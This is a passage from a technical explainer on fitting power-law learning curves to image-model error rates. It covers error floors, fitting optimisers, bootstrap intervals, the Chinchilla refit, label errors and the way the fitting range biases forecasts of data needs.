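The 10% floor is clearly the best candidate here, because the points lie exactly on its curve. With c = 0, the first and last points lie above the fitted line and the middle two lie below it. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking the residuals (the differences between measured and predicted errors) for such patterns, because random noise would scatter the points on both sides of the line without a pattern.

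Step 4 measures the misfit in log E because the misfit from the regression in step 3, which is in log(E − c), can't be compared between candidate values of c. Lowering c adds the same amount to every E − c, which brings their logs closer together and can shrink the misfit even when the curve gets worse. For the four points above, an impossible floor of −100% gives a typical miss of 2.5% in E − c, compared with 5.6% for a floor of zero, but its predictions of E are off by about 14%.

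*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* uses a version of this procedure for M4. With c fixed, it regresses log(E − c) on log x and log(E0 − E) to find a, b and k together. It then adjusts c slightly by gradient descent, in the direction that lowers the misfit, and repeats both steps until the values settle. The paper measures misfit in log(E − c), so its fits have the same bias towards low floors, although it requires c to be positive.

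The search can also run over b. With b fixed, E = a x^(-b) + c is a straight line in x^(-b), so regression gives a and c. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for language-model formulas with two exponents and requires the coefficients and floor to be non-negative. The method minimises squared residuals without taking logs. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that it does not carry over directly to the Huber loss on logs, where a simple regression no longer gives the best a and c.

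### Searching from many starting points

Formulas with more constants, or a Huber loss, usually need a general optimiser, most commonly L-BFGS. It starts from a guess, computes how the misfit changes with each constant, and repeatedly adjusts the constants to reduce the misfit, using its recent steps to estimate the curvature. It stops at the first minimum it finds, which may not be the lowest, so people usually run it from a grid of starting values and keep the best fit.

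The commonly used grid of starting values comes from the Chinchilla study of language models. For a formula with two power-law terms, it has 4,500 starts, combining five values for the log of the floor, six for the log of each coefficient and five for each exponent. For a single image curve, with one power-law term, the same grid has 150. Its starting floors run from 0.37 to 2.7, a sensible range for the cross-entropy of a language model, but an image model's error rate might have a floor of 0.1. L-BFGS can move beyond the grid, but anyone fitting error rates should extend the starting values downward.

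Caballero and colleagues also begin with a grid, but they only evaluate the misfit at each grid point. They then run a single least-squares search from the point with the lowest misfit.

Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that is slower than a grid search but can prove that no better fit exists. They rewrite the power law so that raising any constant raises every prediction. The lowest and highest values of the constants in a region then give the lowest and highest predictions possible there. If even the predictions in that range closest to the data points miss them by more than the best fit found so far, the method discards the region. Otherwise, it splits the region and tests each part.

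They used the method to check L-BFGS fits from 3,125 starts on four sets of language-model runs. The misfit was 2% to 180% above the true minimum. On one dataset, a coarser grid of 32 starts gave a better fit. The method takes much longer with five constants than with three, so it is well suited to single image curves, which have three. It also finds the range of predictions from all fits within, say, 1% of the best, and this range can be very wide.

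### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates how much the constants would change with another set of runs. It draws N points at random with replacement from the N measured points, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and repeats the whole fit. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 80% or 95% of the fitted exponents gives an interval for b. The same refits give intervals for c and for a predicted error.

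The bootstrap works poorly with six points. A resample contains four different points on average, and a quarter of resamples contain three or fewer, which the floor formula can usually fit exactly. A third of resamples leave out the largest run, which constrains the floor most. A better method for short curves is to add random noise to each measured error, scaled to the spread between seeds at that size, and refit the curve each time.

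Both methods cover only random variation between runs. Uneven tuning and an unusually hard test set affect every refit alike, and every refit uses the same formula and fitting range. The interval can therefore be narrow even when the fitted exponent is wrong.

### How the fitting optimiser can mislead

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, call the search for the constants "surprisingly fragile", even though there are only a handful of them. One difficulty is that the constants have very different scales. On the invented curve with a 10% floor, a is about 25 and b is 0.3. Adding 0.01 to a changes the predicted excess error by 0.04%, while adding 0.01 to b changes it by 19% at one billion images, so no single step size suits both. Searching for log a instead of a helps. So does measuring x in units of a dataset size near the middle of the data, such as ten million images,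 so that a becomes the excess error at that size instead of at a single image.

The misfit also has long, nearly flat valleys, because changes in a and b can offset a change in the floor. Along such a valley, an optimiser improves the fit very slowly, so its stopping rule may end the search before it reaches the minimum. Videau and colleagues add that early stopping is more likely when the software estimates slopes by changing each constant slightly instead of calculating the slopes exactly.

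They compared two fitting optimisers, L-BFGS and CMA-ES, on language-model data. For L-BFGS, they computed exact slopes of the misfit, fitted the logarithms of the coefficients, and used 2,000 restarts. CMA-ES uses no slopes. It tries a cloud of candidate constants, keeps the better ones, and moves and reshapes the cloud around them, which lets it adapt to constants with unequal scales. Both reached equally good fits, but L-BFGS needed careful choices of starting values, number of restarts and misfit measure, while CMA-ES worked without tuning.

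Limits on the constants can also make a fit look more precise than it is. In one of their fits, Videau and colleagues allowed a coefficient to go up to 10,000, and it came out as 10,000 with zero spread across five refits. For their own formula the limit was 10 million, and on the same data the coefficient came out as 10 million, again with zero spread. The values didn't vary because the search hit the limit each time.

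Videau and colleagues also tried removing the floor, c, from the search. If two points share the same floor, subtracting one error from the other cancels it. They fitted the remaining constants to these differences, then set c to the median gap between the measured errors and the power-law part. For the standard language-model formula, this cut the average error in predicting the largest runs from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. But on the first dataset, it raised the error in predicting longer training runs from 1.98% to 2.61%.

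### The Chinchilla fit and its correction

The best-documented failure of a fitting optimiser is in work on language models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). They estimated this balance in three ways and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. The third method gave a different answer from the other two. It fitted cross-entropy as a floor plus one power law in model size and another in training tokens, using L-BFGS and the Huber loss on logs.

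In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the original data from a published scatter plot. Each dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the cross-entropy to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 points, left out five models trained on very little text for their size, and refitted the same formula with the same threshold and starting grid.

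| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| Model-size coefficient | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| Model-size exponent | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| Data coefficient | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| Data exponent | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The refit changed the floor and the data exponent but barely changed the model-size term. Halving the data term takes about 7 times as much text with the refitted exponent, compared with 11 times with the original. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, and the refit about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with their other two methods, so the bad fit did not harm the model. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal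 Scaling*, later confirmed the original study's main advice.

The original team confirmed that the cause was averaging the Huber loss over the points instead of summing it. Averaging does not move the minimum, but it makes the loss and its slopes hundreds of times smaller. Both were already small. With a threshold of 0.001, a point that misses by 1% adds only about 0.00001 to the summed loss. The averaged values were small enough to trigger the optimiser's stopping rule before it reached the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei also averaged the loss and kept their software's default settings, so early stopping may explain part of the gap they found between L-BFGS fits and the true minimum.

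The paper also rounded its constants. It printed the data exponent as 0.28, while comments in its source files gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding raises the data term by 13%. Rounding accounts for most of the visible misfit between the printed formula and the points, although the unrounded constants still fit significantly worse than the refit. Rounding causes the same problem in image fits. At one billion images, rounding an exponent from 0.3049 to 0.30 raises the predicted excess error by 11%.

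Early stopping also explains why the published intervals are so narrow. In the original paper's bootstrap, each refit stopped soon after it started, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values. The resulting interval reflected how far the optimiser had moved and gave almost no information about the data. For the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, the paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues ran 4,000 bootstrap refits and found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of training runs, so reaching the published width would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000 (about 510,000 if the ratio is not rounded up from 46 to 50).

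The refit is sensitive to a few data points. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five omitted models, out of 245 in total, the data exponent rose from 0.366 to 0.452 and its standard error nearly tripled. The correction had changed the exponent by about as much.

### What a published fit must report

Besiroglu and colleagues had to read their data from the colours of dots because the original points were not public. Such gaps are common. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to reproduce the fit. Their checklist covers the formula, the training setup, the data collection and the fitting algorithm. For an image-model learning curve, a reader needs:

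- the full formula, the limits placed on each constant, and any constant that ended at its limit;
- what x counts (distinct images, images seen or compute) and in what units, and whether E is a fraction or a percentage;
- the measured points as numbers, including the ones left out of the fit and the reason for leaving them out;
- the network, training length, tuning procedure and number of seeds behind each point;
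- the misfit measure, with the Huber threshold if there is one, and whether the software added or averaged it over the points;
- the fitting optimiser, its starting values and stopping rule, and the misfit it reached;
- the constants to at least four significant figures, with the predicted error at one stated x so that readers can check their own calculation;
- the method behind any interval, including how many points each resample drew and whether every refit converged;
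- the residual at each point, and the code.

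## Why the exponent and the error floor are hard to separate

Even the best-fitting exponent and floor can be far from the values that would predict larger runs. Both estimates depend on how quickly the curve flattens. Over the fitting range, a steep curve that levels off early at a high floor can stay within a fraction of a percentage point of a shallow curve that keeps falling towards a low floor. The two may separate only at the larger dataset sizes being forecast.

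### An exact fit through three points

Three points are enough to show the problem without any fitting software. Take three dataset sizes, each r times the one before, with errors E1, E2 and E3. On the curve E(x) = a x^(-b) + c, each step up in size multiplies the excess error by the same number, r^(-b), so

(E2 − c)/(E1 − c) = (E3 − c)/(E2 − c)

Cross-multiplying gives (E2 − c)² = (E1 − c)(E3 − c). The c² terms cancel, which leaves a linear equation with one solution:

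c = (E1 E3 − E2²)/(E1 + E3 − 2 E2)

Subtracting one error from another removes the floor, so the exponent follows from the two drops in error:

b = log[(E1 − E2)/(E2 − E3)] / log r

Suppose the errors are 30%, 22% and 17% at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million images. The floor c is then (30 × 17 − 22²) / (30 + 17 − 2 × 22) = 26/3, or about 8.7%. The error drops by 8 points and then by 5, so the exponent b is log₁₀(8/5), or about 0.20.

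Both the numerator and the denominator are small differences between much larger numbers, so a slight change in one measurement changes the estimated floor a lot. Only the middle error varies in the table.

| Error at 10 million images | Fitted floor c | Fitted exponent b | Predicted error at 1 billion images | Images needed for 12% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 1.9% | 0.13 | 13.0% | 2 billion |
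| 22.1% | 7.7% | 0.19 | 13.7% | 6 billion |
| 22.0% | 8.7% | 0.20 | 13.9% | 9 billion |
| 21.9% | 9.5% | 0.22 | 14.0% | 15 billion |
| 21.5% | 11.9% | 0.28 | 14.6% | 8 × 10^14 |

Each curve passes exactly through its three points, so the misfit is zero in every row and can't be used to choose between the floors. The predictions at one billion images differ by only 1.6 points, but the number of images needed to reach 12% error differs by a factor of about 400,000. That number is so large in the last row because the floor is just below 12%, and the error falls extremely slowly as it approaches the floor.

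A straight line on log-log axes through the first and last points gives an error of 22.6% at 10 million images. The measured error there is 22%, and this 0.6-point gap is the only evidence for a floor. If the measured error were above 22.6%, the fitted floor c would be negative, and software that requires c to be at least zero would return a power law with no floor.

If seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points at each dataset size, the fitted floor has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the fitted exponent has one of about 0.02. Seed noise alone would therefore rarely produce the first or last row of the table, but uneven tuning could. If poor tuning raised the largest run's error from 17% to 17.5%, the fitted floor would rise from 8.7% to 11.7%.

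Spreading the dataset sizes further apart helps more than repeating runs at the same sizes. With sizes of 1 million, 100 million and 10 billion images on the same curve, the same seed noise gives the estimated floor a standard deviation of 0.34 points. Reaching that precision at the original three sizes would take about 12 runs at each, and the repeats would not correct errors caused by bad tuning.

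### One network, exponents from 0.24 to 0.40

Real image curves have the same problem. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* plots ten-shot ImageNet error against images seen for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized Vision Transformer pretrained on JFT-300M. The researchers fitted the power law with a floor to the points up to 500 million images seen, fixing b at five values from about 0.24 to 0.40 and fitting a and c for each.

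The five curves almost coincide over the measured points. The curve with b = 0.24 fits best, but the curve with b = 0.40 best predicts the error between one and two billion images seen. The difference matters for planning because halving the excess error takes about 18 times as many images if b = 0.24 and about 6 times as many if b = 0.40.

Among curves that pass through the same points, those with a larger exponent b have a higher floor. The later measurements must therefore have flattened sooner than the best-fitting curve implied. Repeated images may be part of the reason. Training on 500 million images takes less than two passes through a set of 300 million distinct images, while training on two billion takes nearly seven.

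The paper argues that researchers should judge fitted constants by how well they extrapolate, and it uses this test to compare formulas on 72 image tasks. Applying the test to a single curve, though, requires the larger runs. The researchers identified 0.40 by looking at the later points. Someone with measurements only up to 500 million images seen would have had no reason to prefer it, and a fair test of it would need measurements beyond two billion.

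### How far apart equally good fits can be

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much forecasts can differ among fits that are almost equally good. They call this a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for very different models that fit the same data about equally well. Their branch-and-bound search, described earlier, depends on rewriting the formula. With one power-law term, it becomes

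E = c + A q^s

where A is the excess error at the smallest x, q = e^(-b), and s is the natural logarithm of x divided by the smallest x. Since s is never negative at a measured point, raising c, A or q can never lower a prediction there.

To find the highest forecast consistent with the data, the search always picks the region of constants with the highest possible forecast, and discards or splits it as before. It stops when the region it picks contains only acceptable fits. The search for the lowest forecast works the same way, but picks the region with the lowest possible forecast.

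Mlodozeniec and Frei took the four sets of language-model runs where the standard L-BFGS fits had misfits 2% to 180% above the minimum, and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. They extended these fits to 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same cross-entropy.

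Part of that range comes from poor optimisation. When a fit's fitting error is well above the minimum, many other fits are at least as good, and denser grids of starting points generally narrowed the range. But the true range could be wider than reported, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found these extreme fits with a local search. The exhaustive search would have taken too much computation for formulas with five constants at such small tolerances.

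These results come from language models, and the formula had separate terms for model size and data. A synthetic example in the same paper is closer to a single image curve because it uses the three-constant power law with a floor. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten points over four orders of magnitude of compute, with 2% random noise. Two fits had misfits within 0.12% of each other but differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute when extrapolated to 300 times the fitting range.

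This example was designed to be ambiguous, and its noise is fairly large by ImageNet standards. At an error of 22%, relative noise of 2% is 0.44 percentage points, about four times the seed noise in the three-point example.

The synthetic points come from a power law with no error floor, whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the fitting range. At 300 times the range, all fits with a misfit within 1% of the minimum predict a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, while the true law gives 0.045. The fitted formula can bend only by approaching a floor, so fitting it to the change in slope produces a floor that the true law doesn't have. Searching every good fit shows how uncertain the constants are if the formula is right, but if it is wrong, the correct prediction can lie outside the range those fits predict.

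### Holding the floor fixed

Another way to test a fit is to set the floor by hand, refit the other constants and see what changes. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this for two types of model that take in images and text and produce text. The first type passes each image through a separately pretrained network, called an encoder. The second has no encoder and feeds patches of pixels almost directly into the language model.

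One study measured cross-entropy on text that accompanied images, at six compute budgets spanning one order of magnitude. It fitted a single floor shared by models with and without an encoder, and a separate exponent for each type. The floor was 0.403, and the exponents were 0.300 with the encoder and 0.378 without it. Lowering the floor to 5% of its fitted value reduced the exponent with the encoder to 0.144.

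The difference between the two exponents was much more stable. As the shared floor moved by up to 10% in either direction, the difference stayed between 0.077 and 0.078, and the misfit rose by at most 27%. The forecast of how much compute models without an encoder would need to catch up was less stable, ranging from 4.8 × 10^21 to 9.0 × 10^21 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

Chen and colleagues therefore have better evidence that one curve is steeper than they have for the value of either exponent or for the catch-up point. Their comparison assumes that both types of model approach the same floor. This is plausible for cross-entropy on the same data if both types can be made large enough that size no longer limits them, but it is a poor assumption for image networks of different fixed sizes.

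### When the floor belongs to the network

The table uses results from Zhai and colleagues to show what can go wrong. For each of three Vision Transformers, it lists the lowest ten-shot ImageNet error at each dataset size, across all training lengths. The fitted constants come from the three-point formulas.

| Network | Parameters | Error, 30 million images | Error, 300 million images | Error, 3 billion images | Floor c | Exponent b | Exponent if c = 0 |
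|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/16 | 22 million | 33.5% | 32.5% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B/16 | 86 million | 28.6% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 23.1% | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| L/16 | 303 million | 27.8% | 20.5% | 18.5% | 17.7% | 0.56 | 0.09 |

Including an error floor in the fit to L/16's three measurements raises the exponent from 0.09 to 0.56. The first value is the average slope of the total error, and the second is the slope of the error above the floor. The exponents for the smaller networks are less reliable. S/16's error falls by only 0.1 points between 300 million and three billion images, which could easily be noise.

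Zhai and colleagues also trained L/16 on one billion images, and its best error was 19.0%. The curve with a floor gives 19.1% at that size, while the pure power law gives 19.7%. The floor improves the fit, but one billion images is inside the fitting range, so this comparison does not test extrapolation.

Seed noise also matters less here than in the invented example. L/16's curve has already flattened, so noise of 0.1 points at each dataset size gives the fitted floor a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

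However, the 17.7% floor is a limit of L/16 rather than of the task. ViT-G/14, with 1.8 billion parameters, reached 15.1% error after pretraining on three billion images. Its extra training does not explain the whole difference, because ViT-g/14, with one billion parameters, reached 15.7% after seeing as many images as the longest L/16 runs.

Training length also affects L/16's fitted floor. On three billion images, doubling the training from two million to four million steps, where Zhai and colleagues stopped, cut its error from 19.5% to 18.5%. If another doubling had cut the error by one more point, to 17.5%, the fit would have given a floor of 15.4% and an exponent of 0.39. On 300 million images, L/16 did best after two million steps and was slightly worse after four million. The limit on training length therefore raised the fitted floor, because only the largest datasets still had room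 to improve.

### When the floor comes from the formula

Different formulas can give different floors for the same points. The invented errors of 30%, 22% and 17% gave a floor of 8.7% and an exponent of 0.20. The alternative formula M3, E = a (1/x + g)^b, can also fit all three points exactly, but with a floor of 14.9% and an exponent of 0.14.

The two formulas give fairly similar predictions at one billion images: 13.9% error for the standard formula and 15.2% for M3. However, the standard formula reaches 12% error at about nine billion images, while M3 never reaches it. Both formulas fit the three points exactly, so those points cannot distinguish them. M3 has the higher floor because its curve flattens much faster near the floor than the standard formula's.

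A fitted floor therefore depends on an assumption about how errors behave at sizes nobody has measured. Comparing floors from different papers makes sense only if the papers used the same formula, and even then any difference between the floors may come from the networks and training lengths.

### Why the floor need not be Bayes error

The Bayes error of a task is the lowest error any classifier could reach, however large the network or training set, given the images and the process that labels them. If annotators would label a photograph "strawberry" 70% of the time and "apple" 30% of the time, even the best guess is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all images.

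Abnar and colleagues tested whether fitted floors could be Bayes error. They fitted few-shot error against pretraining error instead of dataset size, so their floor is the few-shot error they would expect at zero pretraining error. Their argument also applies to the floor of a dataset-size curve.

For a given task, the fitted error floor changed substantially with the pretraining dataset and with the number of labelled images per class, and more labelled images generally lowered it. Neither change affects the test images or their labels, so the Bayes error stays the same. At least part of the fitted floor must therefore come from the pretrained features or from the small number of examples used to train the classifier.

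Abnar and colleagues also looked for the cause within the networks by training few-shot classifiers on features from different layers. On ImageNet, which resembles the pretraining data, later layers gave better results. On microscope images of bowel tissue and aerial photographs of land use, where performance levelled off early, an earlier layer did as well as the last one or better. They concluded that the networks lacked the fine-grained features these tasks need.

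ViT-G/14's errors limit how much different sources can contribute to L/16's 17.7% error floor. With ten labelled images per class, G/14's error was 15.1%, so a larger network with somewhat more training could remove at least 2.6 points. Fine-tuning G/14 on the full ImageNet training set, with larger input images, reduced its error to 9.55%, so another 5.5 points cannot be Bayes error. That leaves at most 9.55 points that can be, and some of those may be errors that a better model would avoid.

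### Wrong labels and ambiguous photographs

Label errors are the most obvious reason for a floor that no network can get below. Suppose a fraction w of the test labels are wrong at random, and the network never happens to guess a wrong label. If its true error follows a x^(-b) + c, its measured error is

(1 − w) a x^(-b) + (1 − w) c + w

If a fraction w of the labels are wrong, the exponent stays the same, but the floor rises from c to (1 − w)c + w. With no other source of a floor, 6% wrong labels would produce a floor of 6%. Fitting a pure power law to the resulting errors would give too small an exponent.

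Estimates of w for ImageNet have grown as researchers checked the labels more thoroughly. The competition organisers checked 1,500 test images and found errors in only a third of one percent. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports 2,916 errors, or about 6%, among the 50,000 validation images. People checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged, so the count omits any errors it missed. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which describes a large relabelling of the validation set, shows that label errors also carry over into test sets derived from ImageNet.

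*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a relabelling of 625 ImageNet categories in which about 5% of the images fit none of ImageNet's labels. Other images fit several labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) cites a finding that nearly half of the errors made by top ImageNet models were valid labels that the annotators had not recorded. Multilabel evaluation counts any valid label as correct, so its error rates are not directly comparable with single-label ones, as *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* points out.

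The number of valid labels also depends on the annotators' instructions. Under an early version of the protocol for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, annotators labelled some objects only if they looked hard enough, because these objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only after zooming in. Different instructions would therefore give a different Bayes error for the same photographs.

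Only the label mistakes that a model cannot predict from the image add to the Bayes error, so these percentages cannot simply be added to the floor. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a model that always gave the correct label would have a top-1 error of about 6% on the original labels. A model could have a lower error by reproducing some of the wrong labels. It could learn to do this if the training labels contained the same systematic mistakes, such as regular confusion between two similar breeds of dog.

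Label errors matter more as networks improve, because the networks stop getting easy images wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes a search for images that many classifiers get wrong, followed by tests of 36 other models. These models averaged 23% accuracy on one group of the difficult images. About half of their errors (49%) were on images with wrong labels, and the rest were on images with correct labels. Their accuracy was 45% on the images in that group whose labels had passed a check.

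Correcting the labels changes how error is measured, so the curve has to be fitted again. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced Reassessed Labels (ReaL), which removed more than half of the original labelling mistakes. It found that progress on the original labels had become less closely linked to progress on ReaL over time. The predictions of some then-recent models also matched ReaL more often than the original labels did.

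Zhai and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned models shows how much the choice of labels can matter:

| Model | Error on original labels | Error on ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-L, a large ResNet | 12.46% | 9.46% |
| ViT-H/14 | 11.45% | 9.28% |
| Meta Pseudo Labels, a network trained partly on labels from another network | 9.8% | 8.98% |
| ViT-G/14 | 9.55% | 9.19% |

ViT-G/14's error was 2.9 points lower than BiT-L's on the original ImageNet labels but only 0.3 points lower on the ReaL labels. Zhai and colleagues took the small gain on ReaL as a sign that ImageNet classification was close to saturation. But the network trained with Meta Pseudo Labels had a lower ReaL error than ViT-G/14, despite a higher error on the original labels, so ViT-G/14's 9.19% was not the floor for ReaL.

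## How the choice of fitting range changes the exponent

The fitted exponent depends on which part of the learning curve the fit covers, even when every measurement is accurate. On log-log axes, the curve is shallow near guessing level, steeper in the middle and shallow again near its floor, so the slope of a fitted straight line changes with the range.

### Two biases with opposite effects on forecasts

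The table shows an invented curve on which error falls from 100% at tiny dataset sizes to a floor of 10%. The curve follows M4 with k = 1 and b = 0.5.

| Training images | Error | Local exponent since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.8% | |
| 10,000 | 78.4% | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 55.0% | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 31.6% | 0.24 |
| 10 million | 18.2% | 0.24 |
| 100 million | 12.8% | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 10.9% | 0.07 |

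A line through the first two points predicts 57% error at one million images, where the curve gives 32%. Points near guessing level make the slope too shallow and the forecast too pessimistic. A line through the points at 100,000 and one million images is too optimistic, predicting 6% error at one billion images, which is below the error floor.

*Persistence without Multifractality in Tropical Atlantic SST Indices* (2026), a study of sea temperatures, points out that when the data span two regimes, a single power law fitted to the whole range estimates the exponent of neither. The fitted exponent is a compromise that depends partly on how many points each regime contributes. Someone who trains ten small networks and two large ones will therefore get a slope that mostly describes the small ones.

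A falling local exponent is not proof of a floor either. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) analyses curves of the form

E(x) = A x^(-b) (1 + g x^(-p) − h x^(-q))

where g and h are positive and q is larger than p. The error goes to zero, yet the local exponent starts below b, rises above it and then slowly comes back down to b. Measurements from the last stretch alone would look like the start of a floor.

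### The falling exponent of ViT-L/16

Zhai and colleagues published enough measurements of ViT-L/16 to follow its local exponent over a 200-fold range. In the table, x is the number of images seen, and the error is ten-shot error on ImageNet. The network's size is fixed, and the pretraining set has three billion distinct images.

| Training steps | Images seen | Error | Local exponent since the row above |
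|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 82 million | 50.3% | |
| 30,000 | 120 million | 42.3% | 0.43 |
| 60,000 | 250 million | 33.1% | 0.35 |
| 120,000 | 490 million | 28.5% | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.6 billion | 23.2% | 0.17 |
| 1.2 million | 4.9 billion | 20.3% | 0.12 |
| 2 million | 8.2 billion | 19.5% | 0.08 |
| 4 million | 16.4 billion | 18.5% | 0.08 |

The drop is too large to be noise, because the same network trained on one billion distinct images gives 0.42, 0.33 and 0.21 for the first three local exponents, within about 0.02 of the values in the table. Repeated images can't explain most of the drop either, because the exponent had already fallen to 0.17 before the network had seen three billion images.

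The limited size of L/16 probably contributes to the flattening, but ViT-g/14, which has more than three times as many parameters, flattened too. Its local exponents from 120,000 to four million steps are 0.19, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04. The training schedule may account for some of the steepness at the start. The learning rate climbs from zero over the first 10,000 steps, which is half of the shortest run, so that run probably has a higher error than its number of images alone would produce.

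None of these points is close to the error rate of random guessing, so the curve shows only the bias at the large end. A straight line fitted on log-log axes has a slope of 0.32 through the first four points, 0.18 through all eight and 0.10 through the last four. The next table shows fits to only the shorter runs and the error they predict at four million steps, where the actual error was 18.5%. The fits in the last three columns include an error floor, found by the scanning procedure described earlier.

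| Steps covered by the fit | b if c = 0 | Prediction if c = 0 | b with a floor | Floor c | Prediction with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 to 120,000 | 0.32 | 9.1% | 0.9 | 23% | 23.1% |
| 20,000 to 400,000 | 0.25 | 12.2% | 0.7 | 20% | 20.5% |
| 20,000 to 1.2 million | 0.22 | 14.5% | 0.6 | 18% | 19.1% |

The straight line underestimates the error and the floor formula overestimates it, and both improve as the fitting range grows. The first fit with a floor puts the floor, c, above errors that the same network later reached. The network's local exponent falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and the formula can reproduce the quick fall only by placing the floor just below the last fitted point.

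Adding a floor therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the range, and it doesn't always raise the forecast. In the ViT-B/16 example of the trade-off between b and c, the best-fitting curve with a floor predicted errors that were too low.

### Seven vision tasks and four formulas

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested how well small training sets predict the results of larger ones. They used seven tasks:

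- classification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 categories) and ImageNet;
- finding objects in everyday photographs (the PASCAL VOC dataset) and in three dimensions around a car (nuScenes);
- labelling every pixel of a driving scene (BDD100K), and labelling a bird's-eye map of a car's surroundings (nuScenes).

For each task, they trained the same network with the same method on subsets of the data. They fitted four rising curves to the scores, using 10%, 20% or 50% of the full training set (20%, 30% or 50% for VOC). They then compared the predictions with the scores of networks trained on larger subsets, up to the full set.

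The four formulas were a power law, a logarithm, an "algebraic root" and an arctangent. The last two level off. Mahmood and colleagues chose all four because they rise at a decreasing rate, as most learning curves do, but gave no theoretical reason to expect an arctangent. For large x, the gap between an arctangent and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/x, which implies an exponent of 1 for the excess error.

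The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error on ImageNet, in percentage points of top-1 accuracy.

| Formula | Fitted to 10% of the data | Fitted to 20% | Fitted to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 23.9 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Logarithm | 17.2 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Algebraic root | 60.1 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Arctangent | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

With half of the data, at least one formula came within one point on every task. Part of this improvement comes from the shorter extrapolation, since the full dataset is only two times larger than the fitted data instead of ten times larger, as it is when fitting to 10%.

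The arctangent did best on all three classification datasets at every size. For three-dimensional detection from 10% of the data, however, it missed by 13.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the power law and 0.8 for the logarithm.

These results are weaker evidence against E(x) = a x^(-b) + c than they look, because Mahmood and colleagues fitted accuracy instead of error and allowed the power to be positive. With a positive power, predicted accuracy grows without limit. Fitting accuracy instead of error can change a forecast from too low to too high. On the invented curve at the start of this section, accuracy is 8.2% at 1,000 images, 21.6% at 10,000 and 68% at one million. A pure power law through the first two accuracies predicts 151% at one million images, while one through the corresponding errors predicts an accuracy of 43%.

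Something similar probably happened in the experiments. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the power law fitted to 10% of the data had an average prediction error of 276 points on a scale with a maximum of 100.

The fit also gave each point twice the weight of the one before it, to make the curve follow the larger subsets more closely. With ten points, the last four carry 94% of the weight, so the effective fitting range is much shorter than the nominal one.

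### From accuracy errors to image counts

Mahmood and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many images a team should collect to reach a target. On ImageNet, their network needed about 900,000 images for 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to 600,000 images were off by 1 to 6 points for the accuracy at 900,000, and by 120,000 to 310,000 for the number of images needed. The largest error was a 34% underestimate, which would have led the team to conclude that it already had roughly enough images.

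For small misses, the percentage error in the data requirement is roughly the percentage error in E divided by the local exponent. When E is 33%, a miss of one percentage point is 3% of E. This changes the data requirement by about 10%, or 90,000 images out of 900,000, if the local exponent is 0.3, and by about 30% if it is 0.1. Forecasts of data needs are therefore least reliable where the curve is flat, which is often where people want to know whether to buy more data.

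A formula with a low prediction error can still give a poor estimate of how much data is needed. The arctangent fitted to 10% of ImageNet had the smallest prediction error of the four formulas, but it overestimated the data needed to reach 67%, giving about 4.5 million images, five times the number needed. Its curve levelled off only slightly above the target, so a small error in that level greatly changes the estimated number of images.

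One remedy is to collect data in rounds. The team buys the estimated number of images, trains again, refits the curve with the new score and updates its estimate. If an estimate is too low, the team can buy more images in another round, but if it is too high, the money has already been spent on images the team didn't need. Mahmood and colleagues simulated up to five rounds, starting from 10% of the data (20% for VOC). They read each new score off the measured learning curve instead of training a new network.

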